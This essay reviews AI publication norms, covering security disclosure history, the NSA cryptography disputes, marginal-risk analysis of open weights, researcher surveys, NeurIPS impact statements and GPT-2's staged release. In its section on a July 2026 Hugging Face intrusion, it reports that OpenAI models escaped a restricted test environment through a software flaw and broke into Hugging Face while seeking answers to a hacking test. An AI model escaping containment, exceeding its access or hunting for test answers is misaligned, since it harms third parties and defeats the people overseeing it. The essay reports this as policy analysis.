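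Much of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher warns the maker about a flaw first and publishes after a set time. In 2001 CERT allowed 45 days and Microsoft proposed 30. Schneier wanted researchers to promise publication within a few weeks and keep to the date. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and pressure to do so. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes warning the maker and then publishing as the usual practice in the field.

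### The cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Academic cryptographers had an earlier and more serious fight over publication. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles that underlie modern encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' messages and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. According to a declassified agency history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA regarded the technique as classified even though it accepted that the two men had used no secret material.

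In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the IEEE to warn that cryptography papers planned for its upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Martin Hellman's students at first wanted to present their work regardless, but Stanford's lawyer thought a tenured professor could better endure a court case, so Hellman spoke for them while they stood on stage. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

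*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a Patent Office order that forbade George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests.

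In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of nine people, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. It recommended a trial of voluntary review instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would return it promptly with its objections and, as far as it could, its reasons. Authors who disagreed could go to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Only Davida dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in actual systems, and feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

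By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with their authors. The system lasted a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It is the best precedent for pre-publication review in machine learning, and it shows that review need not stifle a field. But researchers had volunteered those papers, so the small number of objections is weak evidence about researchers who would rather not submit their work. Wallerstein adds that cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and a government agency that understood the work thoroughly. Machine learning has none of these advantages. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while a journal was considering it.

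Meanwhile the National Security Agency secretly persuaded IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard from 64 bits to 56, having asked for 48. A shorter key is easier to break. In 1979 the agency's director, Bobby Inman, publicly called the allegation of tampering "totally false". Researchers who distrust official requests for secrecy can reasonably cite this episode.

Later events supported Hellman's argument more than Inman's. Few people outside governments wanted encryption at first, so the NSA lost less than Inman had feared. Inman later worried about weak protection for commercial computers, as Hellman had in the 1970s, and said he would now want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach companies. Yet Hellman's own conduct troubled him. He recalled listening to his ego during the dispute and thinking "Go with this, you've got a tiger by the tail", although he still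 would have done most of what he did.

Hellman risked prosecution, so anyone who judged him by his willingness to make sacrifices would have considered him principled. By his own account, the prospect of influence also motivated him.

### The claims that AI researchers borrowed

When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, much of the vocabulary of the dispute came from debates about disclosure in computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure, and critics used security arguments against it. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that generated fake news so that researchers could study defences against it, published its work on similar grounds. The argument for openness borrowed from computer security has four parts.

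| Claim | Premise from computer security | Conclusion about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Many readers find flaws | Outsiders who can inspect a program find mistakes that its maker missed | Developers should publish weights so that outsiders can find dangerous behaviour |
| Attackers will get the capability anyway | Criminals sometimes know of a flaw long before its maker does | Withholding a model mainly holds back honest people |
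| Defenders need the same tools | Working attack code is the way to check that a repair works | People who guard against misuse need the model itself |
| Secrecy breeds false confidence | Companies call a system secure when nobody may test it | A laboratory's assurances about a private model deserve little trust |

Someone can favour openness without relying much on the arguments they give for it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing a language model on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model, he accepted that these models carried dangers but said that the dangers called for openness, as in security research. He may have learned more in between, but the change gives some reason to suspect that he wanted to publish from the start and switched arguments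 to support that.

### Who can make a repair, and how fast

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent harm. For both groups, they ask whether people would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether those people can use it. For defenders, they also ask how many people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread.

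These questions have favorable answers for software flaws. A programmer can often write a repair, called a patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Schneier was less optimistic about installation, since a great many computers in 2001 lacked available patches, but publication clearly led to repairs.

Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than software. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can patch. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring ordinary calls and would sometimes flag innocent ones. The Grover team also found that attackers could make fake articles harder to catch by keeping only those that passed a detector, unless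 the detector trained on many of the articles they kept.

Computer security researchers' practice of publishing vulnerabilities can cause conflict in fields where repairs are slow, such as physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, acknowledging that no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of abandoning master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following ordinary practice in computer security.

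Neither a published software flaw nor published model weights can be recalled, but a patch makes the details of the flaw nearly useless to an attacker, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. Full disclosure worked because a company with an insecure product hears from angry customers and can fix it. By contrast, someone whose voice a criminal has copied with a model may never have heard of that model, and its developer cannot repair the telephone system. Publishing weights therefore puts much less pressure on anyone to produce a remedy.

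These differences weaken some of the four claims more than others. Many people can find flaws in an open model, but they have to do it by experiment, because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. Their findings may improve the next model but do not change the copies already in circulation. The claim about false confidence applies better to models. Schneier describes how Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical, and customers had to trust one side or the other. If only the laboratory may test its model, the public is in the same position, but structured access for independent testers would address that without publishing the weights.

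Whether defenders need the same tools as attackers depends on the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. But in computer security, the same program can help an attacker find a flaw to exploit and help the system's owner find and fix it. The argument from computer security is therefore most convincing for models whose dangerous skill is breaking into computers.

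The claim about attackers depends on the attacker. Publication most helps those who can use a result but could not have produced it, a range of capability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone can be small for a software flaw, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find. For a leading AI model, it includes everyone who has the skill to run the model but not the money to train one.

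Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases. They reasoned from examples and did not measure harm. They also left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, which could outweigh a loss of security. Both worked at a centre devoted to AI governance, with funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, a major supporter of research on AI risk, so they had some interest in this conclusion.

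### Disclosure after a delay

Computer security researchers usually wait before publishing a software flaw. Some AI researchers cite their field in favour of immediate release, but its usual practice supports a delay. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 in 2019, made a better argument when he compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws. But a month suits software because programmers can often write a patch in that time. If telephone banks needed a year to stop identifying customers by voice, the same reasoning would support waiting a year before releasing a model that copies voices.

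Schneier defended full disclosure against Microsoft but made exceptions. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if nobody could easily fix them and exploiting them would cause serious harm. He also thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute attack tools that need no skill. A downloadable model that breaks into computers on request would be such a tool. Defenders of openness can also cite him, because he noted that most tools have good and bad uses and, when in doubt, preferred to give information to the people who need it even if criminals got it too.

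Coordinated disclosure would also place obligations on laboratories that withhold models. A laboratory that followed it would tell the people who could prepare defences, set a date, and then release the model or explain what had changed. One that withholds a model indefinitely, without identifying anyone who is preparing defences, is closer to the companies that kept flaws in their products secret before the 1990s. Software practice gives less guidance when no repair is likely, because the waiting period has no natural end and someone must decide whether the benefits of release justify a permanent risk.

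### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models often reply that critics blame the models for dangers that already existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this reply into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They assess marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what is possible with closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst works through six steps for one kind of misuse at a time. The table gives their two worked examples, with their judgments as of February 2024.

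| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, small groups or states search programs for weaknesses | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | Photo editing and face-swapping tools exist, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
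| 3. Existing defences | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove images, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images, and non-experts can use a model tuned to depict one person |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Difficult, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
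| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Safeguards on future models will not affect those already released |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be correct, but that it isn't enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk.

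The paper lists several of its 25 authors as working for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, GitHub, Mozilla and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. Its finding on sexual images is the more telling of the two because it identifies a serious harm from open models that these employers would prefer not to publicise.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. It does not weigh the marginal benefits of release against the risks, so it cannot determine whether a laboratory should publish. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and it cannot make developers and online platforms cooperate.

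Using existing risk as the baseline is harder to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten successive models each add 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before. Each release looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that researchers should not excuse a publication by pointing to how much others have already published. An analyst could reply that society does face the existing risk, and that withholding the eleventh model will not undo the first ten. Both arguments are right, because a decision about one release and a rule for a series of releases need different baselines.

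Step six is also relevant to research on safeguards that people cannot remove from open weights. Some researchers train models to resist harmful fine-tuning, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. A reliable method would be the closest equivalent to a patch applied in advance. But users can still easily remove the safeguards of open models, and a new method would not fix models that people have already downloaded.

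### The argument that withholding is futile

Many researchers go beyond the marginal-risk argument and claim that a laboratory gains nothing by withholding a model, because somebody else will soon release an equivalent. This prediction has been largely accurate so far. Open-weight models were already less than a year behind the best closed ones when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model up to then. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that developers in a blind test preferred Kimi K3's code for web pages to that of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The result makes a lag of years implausible, though one test of one skill does not show that the gap has closed.

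Shevlane and Dafoe object to researchers using the prediction that others will publish as an excuse to publish themselves. They accept that the prediction may be right, but every laboratory can use the same excuse, and the predicted release may then happen only because everyone expected it. They want each researcher to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also reject arguments based only on the most capable wrongdoers, because a hostile state may be able to build its own language model but most fraudsters cannot.

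Their question is the right one for a conference or a group of laboratories that can agree on a rule, but it is less useful to a single American company that expects a Chinese competitor to publish within months regardless. That company should ask what a few months' delay would achieve. If its model finds flaws in widely used software, a few months could be enough for software makers to repair many of them, which has long been the assumption behind coordinated disclosure. If the model produces convincing fake voices and nobody is changing how banks identify customers, a short delay achieves very little. The argument that delay is futile is therefore weakest for hacking ability, even though defenders also have the best claim to hacking tools.

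### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, and the company's response became the best-known example of a defender who needed an open model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run its own code on the company's computers, then stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 actions. To reconstruct what had happened, Hugging Face first tried leading language models through their developers' commercial services.

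The analysis required sending those services large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Hugging Face says the models did in hours what would usually take days, and that no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused much of the work.

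The episode contradicts an assumption in the 2024 analysis of marginal risk by Kapoor and colleagues, who judged the danger from automated flaw-finding low partly because they expected defenders to keep better access to the best tools. In this case the attacker had better access. But they had also foreseen the difficulty the safeguards ran into, which is that searching for flaws is not necessarily misuse and a developer cannot easily tell a defender from a criminal. Willison, a software developer and widely read blogger, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms efforts to secure software.

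The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for open weights in general. The company makes its money from open models, and the time saved is its own estimate. GLM-5.2 did not need to be the most capable model to read a log, so the case supports having good open models available but does not show that every leading model should be open. Prearranged access for security teams to closed models without the usual refusals would have removed the main obstacle, although Hugging Face would still have had to send attack data outside the company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which a company arguing only for its own interests would probably have left out. The company advised other defenders to test, before an attack comes, a capable model that they can run themselves.

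OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own closed models were responsible for the attack, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. Forlini reported that they had escaped a restricted test environment through a flaw in another company's software and were looking for the answers to a hacking test in Hugging Face's datasets. Keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack, but it did allow OpenAI to deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards. If the prototype's weights had been public, OpenAI could have shut down only its own copy.

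## Researchers' answers in surveys and to a conference rule on societal impact

Researchers who chose to argue publicly about GPT-2 or Hugging Face may hold stronger opinions than most of their colleagues. Surveys also reach researchers who stay out of public debate. The most useful survey on publication ran in autumn 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest version of GPT-2. Most respondents supported some review of risky work before publication.

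### The 2019 survey

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015 or 2018. Of these, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire between 16 September and 13 October 2019.

The questionnaire defined pre-publication review as a strong institutional norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work with "some chance of adverse impacts". The lead and senior authors would have to take part in the discussion, which would last at least an hour and could lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. The questionnaire asked respondents to consider how much of researchers' time this would take, and then to rate the statement "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice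 pre-publication ..."

Of the 373 people who answered, 20 per cent agreed strongly and 39 per cent agreed somewhat. Another 19 per cent disagreed somewhat, 14 per cent disagreed strongly, and 6 per cent did not know. So 59 per cent of respondents supported this form of limit, although their field has a reputation for resisting limits.

But the requirement is mild. The authors have to talk for an hour, which they could do among themselves, and no outsider gets the power to stop a paper. A researcher could agree to this, hold the discussion, and still publish everything.

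Each respondent also rated how openly researchers should share three project outputs from a list of seven. The scale ran from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share, and a 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to.

| Output | All respondents | Academics | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
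| Results | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

The largest share of respondents, 84 per cent, thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods. Only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model, which was the main subject of later disputes.

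The other 78 per cent were not necessarily happy for laboratories to withhold models. The average rating for a trained model fell between encouraging researchers to share it and demanding a very strong reason if they don't. Someone who gave that rating could support review in general and still be angry with OpenAI in 2019 because she thought its reason for holding back GPT-2 was weak. Respondents who knew more about AI safety research, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support review but not noticeably less keen on sharing. Apparently many people in the field did not see review and sharing as opposites.

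Researchers' resistance may also depend on who imposes the limit. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations averaged 2.12, OpenAI 1.50, Google 1.35, the US government 0.94 and Facebook 0.58. A researcher who would accept review by her professional association might well refuse the same review by a government, and the question about review did not distinguish between these cases.

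### Employers and sharing

On average, academics gave higher ratings than company researchers to sharing algorithms, code, data and models. The two groups agreed closely on descriptions and results, which every paper contains anyway. The difference over models is consistent with self-interest, since academics more often depend on models that somebody else trained.

This evidence is thin because Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between academia and industry, only 42 company researchers rated trained models, and some respondents belonged to both groups. Where respondents had studied seemed to matter more. Those with first degrees from Asia rated trained models 4.04 on average, compared with 3.16 for those with first degrees from North America, though these groups had only 45 and 34 members.

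### Who answered, and what it cost them

The 373 people who answered the question about review were 12 per cent of the 3,030 contacted. If support among the rest was below about 49 per cent, most of those contacted did not support review. A ten-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is plausible, especially as concern about safety predicted support and may also make people more willing to answer questions about governing AI.

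Zhang and colleagues checked for response bias by looking up public information on 446 people who had not replied. Respondents were more often doctoral students (33 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of non-respondents) and had published less influential work on average. The team saw no "concerning levels of response bias", but it could only compare careers, so it could not tell whether the two groups held different opinions. The team included Dafoe and had the same kind of stake in its results as he and Shevlane had in theirs, but it registered its analysis in advance, which reduced its freedom to pick convenient results.

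Answering also required nothing of respondents beyond a median of 17 minutes. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on them. Perhaps they would, but answering did not require them to do either. The roughly 3,000 Google employees who signed a petition against a Pentagon contract in 2018 at least protested to their own employer. Supporting pre-publication review took even less commitment, since the question was about what institutions should do, not about the respondent's next paper.

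### Surveys since 2019

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 2019 questions on review and sharing, or to cover a broad sample of AI researchers' views on whether governments should restrict open weights. This gap matters because the 2019 respondents had GPT-2 in mind and might answer differently about models that break into computer systems.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which concerned risks in general. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses analysed amount to about 4 per cent of those emailed. Of these respondents, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

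When respondents named their greatest worry, 10.6 per cent described malicious use, more than chose any other topic. Risk-based limits are meant to address this worry. Another 3.9 per cent named the concentration of power in a few companies, which defenders of open weights often cite, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. But a person's greatest worry is weak evidence of the policy they would accept, since someone who worries most about jobs may still favour withholding a dangerous model.

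O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise earlier surveys, including one by the Pew Research Center in which 1,013 AI experts and the American public both wanted more regulation. People can want more regulation in general and still oppose nearly any particular rule. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey about hypothetical AI systems with experiences of their own. AI researchers rated several policies, with negative numbers meaning disagreement. They disliked a government ban (an average of −0.91) and disliked governments doing nothing even more (−1.17). They were almost neutral on regulation now (−0.09) and most favoured developers putting safeguards in place now (0.79). Because this topic is very different from open weights, the survey only hints that researchers prefer caution that their own field administers.

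The answers a survey offers can affect its results as much as its subject does. In 2013 a survey of machine learning researchers offered a choice between fully open and closed peer review, and 80 per cent recommended open review. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) added partly open options. Between 25 and 40 per cent of respondents supported full openness, depending on the policy, while 85 to 90 per cent supported full or partial openness. Opinion may have shifted in twelve years, but some of the people who chose full openness in 2013 had probably wanted something in between. A survey on open weights that offered only "release" and "withhold" would have the same defect. The 2019 question on review also had no neutral answer.

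Respondents sometimes object to a survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in a survey that asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered the risk a concern. Both have a point, and van Erven's objection would also apply to a question about "dangerous" models that didn't describe the danger.

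### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS introduced a rule that produced some evidence of researchers' conduct as well as their opinions. The rule, as quoted in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), asked every author to discuss "the broader impact of their work, including possible societal consequences—both positive and negative". The idea came from Hecht and colleagues, who proposed in 2018 that computer scientists use peer review to make one another face the harms of their inventions. An organiser told Shevlane in an interview that complaints about papers at the 2019 conference also played a part. One of those papers described a system that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

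The rule placed a small burden on researchers, since the statement did not count toward the page limit and those doing theoretical work could say that they foresaw no impact. Reviewers could not reject a paper for its statement alone, but they could flag one for ethics advisers. The programme chairs forwarded 13 papers to the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

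*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses all 1,898 statements written under the rule, which averaged about seven sentences. Around 90 per cent of papers discussed impact instead of declaring that the requirement did not apply. Because the statement was compulsory, this is better evidence that researchers followed the rule than that they agreed with it. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined 300 statements more closely and found that they covered privacy, labour, the environment and other effects, and varied in how specific and certain they were. The organisers had deliberately given little guidance on what to write, hoping that the first year's statements would show later authors what to do.

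Shevlane concluded from his interviews and from social media that the conference's requirement to write a statement on societal impact was not very popular. He quotes a 2020 survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which one researcher called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers" and another remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified to predict social effects. Some supporters said that writing the statement made them think.

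The complaints are weak evidence of motive, because an author who resents unpaid work and an author who thinks speculation has no place in a scientific paper would both call the statement fiction. The complaints are also not a defence of openness, because the rule did not require anyone to withhold anything.

### Why reviewers could not enforce it

In principle the new process allowed the conference to refuse to publish dangerous results, but Shevlane argues that it became a way of teaching researchers to reflect. For 2021 the organisers dropped the separate statement, added a question about negative impacts to a checklist, and recruited 105 ethics reviewers. They described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". The conference rejected one of the nine papers that the reviewers found most troubling and accepted the other eight after their authors rewrote parts of them.

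One of the eight presented a method for identifying people by their style, such as how they play chess. Its introduction suggested that the method could work in other domains, and the programme chairs asked for more discussion of the ethics. The authors added a section arguing that it was better to study such identification first in a harmless setting. Reviewers of another paper, on steering language models, objected to its optimism about misuse, and its authors added a sentence taken from one reviewer's comments. Both papers were accepted after these additions, and their methods became public.

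Shevlane traces this weakness to the conference paper system that the organisers built on. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, but harm to society usually builds up over many papers. Research is also separate from the products that companies later make with it, so reviewers have little idea who will use a method or for what. Authors also have a reason to leave controversial topics out of their statements. Many papers are already on arXiv before the conference decides, so rejection denies them the honour of acceptance but leaves the method online.

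Scientists have tried to use peer review to keep research secret. Shevlane recounts that in 1939 Leo Szilard and other physicists, afraid of a German atomic bomb, arranged for *Physical Review* to record when it received papers on nuclear fission but publish them later, so that each author could still claim credit for the discovery. The plan failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. NeurIPS had no such arrangement, so a researcher who held back a paper there would have risked losing credit to a rival.

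Other conferences, including ICML, ICLR and the main meetings on language and computer vision, soon adopted versions of the rule. Shevlane's account of NeurIPS ends with the 2021 conference. The organisers had already rewritten the requirement once by then, so its present form may differ.

### Supporting review and submitting to it

The complaints about the NeurIPS statement in 2020 do not show that the field was hypocritical, although 59 per cent of respondents had supported review in 2019. The people who complained may have come from the third of respondents who already opposed review. The statement also differed from the review that respondents had endorsed, which was a serious discussion that could change a decision, for work with some chance of harm. The conference asked every author for a few paragraphs, whether or not the work was risky, and these rarely changed anything, so someone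 who wanted real review could reasonably find them pointless.

To measure the gap between what researchers say and what they do, someone would have to survey them and then track the same people's conduct. The survey team could have offered each respondent a confidential review of their next risky paper by a scientific association, then counted how many accepted and how many followed advice to leave something out. This would still miss researchers who had privately decided that none of their papers was risky.

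## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

Researchers answered the 2019 survey in the eighth month of a real dispute about publication. On 14 February of that year OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. Other researchers had to decide whether to wait for OpenAI, rebuild the model themselves or hold back similar models of their own. Some of those choices meant losing time or credit.

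### The announcement

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model could continue an opening line with a page or more of plausible prose, though it usually needed a few attempts and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a paper, a model about 8 per cent of that size, and code for generating text, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

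OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It called the policy an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that keeping the weights private would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

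The fullest account of how OpenAI reached the decision comes from Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, given the pseudonym Cameron, recalled that colleagues who tried the model in 2018 told him not to release it before the American elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake stories about Theresa May and Brexit and was alarmed by how good they were. He said that OpenAI withheld the model partly to prevent misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing", to start changing the field's habits before more dangerous models arrived.

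Competition affected the timing. In January 2019 a Google blog post about a related model had listed writing long, realistic articles among the model's exciting applications, and Cameron and his colleagues wanted to frame the subject before Google did. His private reasons match the public ones fairly well, but he gave them in 2020, after he had had a year to defend the decision.

### Four releases in nine months

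OpenAI first described its plan as a staged release in May. The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts, which are slightly higher than the ones it first announced.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 samples of text from each version, and access to larger versions for selected partners |
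| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models, and a first report on social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and the final report |

Four outside groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined the model's use by extremists. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

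In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported what OpenAI had learned about misuse. They monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the announcement had attracted them. By mid-May the talk had declined.

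Monitoring of this kind can't detect a careful criminal group or a government, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of visible misuse is also hard to interpret, because both critics who thought the model harmless and defenders who thought the delay was working would have expected it.

OpenAI reported in August that Cornell researchers had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team might. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI cited the small gain over the August version as a reason to release the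 full model. That comparison was fair for deciding whether to take this last step, but the gain over the May version was more than four times as large.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts representing four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and used it to generate synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could do the same, but OpenAI did not know of any who had done so.

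Detecting machine-written text reliably was difficult. OpenAI's program caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. If one article in a hundred on a website were machine-written, and the program also flagged 5 per cent of human writing (a rate invented for this example), then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 written by people. About five in six of the flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

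All these results describe a model of 2019. Moonshot's Kimi K3 of 2026 has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

### Objections

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the reaction of academic language researchers had been largely negative. Howard had co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, and had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2.

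Many critics worried about the effect on other researchers. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and director of machine learning research at Nvidia, told The Verge that the decision "put academics at a big disadvantage". Most universities could not afford to train such a model, so they could not check OpenAI's results or build on them. VentureBeat reported her concern that the burden would fall hardest on students and on researchers in marginalised communities. She also thought that withholding the model would not work, since any well-funded propagandist could rebuild it.

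Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. He told The Verge that people who spread false stories mostly copy and paste from other stories, so they rarely need help writing well. Spam filters also look at signals such as the sender's IP address and recent activity, which fluent text does not disguise. Rao complained that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous. His complaint was true of the announcement, which listed possible misuses without estimating how likely any of them was.

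OpenAI's handling of the press annoyed even people who were undecided about the release. It briefed journalists under an embargo, and some reporters used the full model before researchers could. One headline claimed the model was so powerful it had to be locked up for the good of humanity. Rao thought reporters were repeating a story that OpenAI had supplied. François Chollet, creator of the widely used Keras software library, called the announcement a publicity stunt, and laboratories have faced the same accusation over later models.

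The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had made its decision. It doubted that any single laboratory could objectively judge the ethical and policy effects of its own work, and wanted independent researchers to agree on a process first. Until then, it argued, OpenAI should at least give academics the full model. It also rejected the label "responsible disclosure", because OpenAI had set no date for publication and had no manufacturer to warn.

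The EFF was right about the missing date, and the staged release announced in May only partly addressed this, since OpenAI promised larger versions without saying when. But the EFF also claimed that no finite delay could reduce the risk. That does not follow from the lack of a manufacturer, because schools, newspapers and websites can prepare for a new kind of forgery, even if slowly.

### Defences

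Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told The Verge that the laboratory was "acutely aware" of the disadvantage to researchers and was considering ways to let more of them test the model. He conceded that the announcement should have distinguished more clearly between GPT-2's own abilities and the risks of more advanced text generators. His main argument was that OpenAI could release the model later but could not take it back once released. This is a reason to wait when the evidence is poor, but it does not determine how long to wait.

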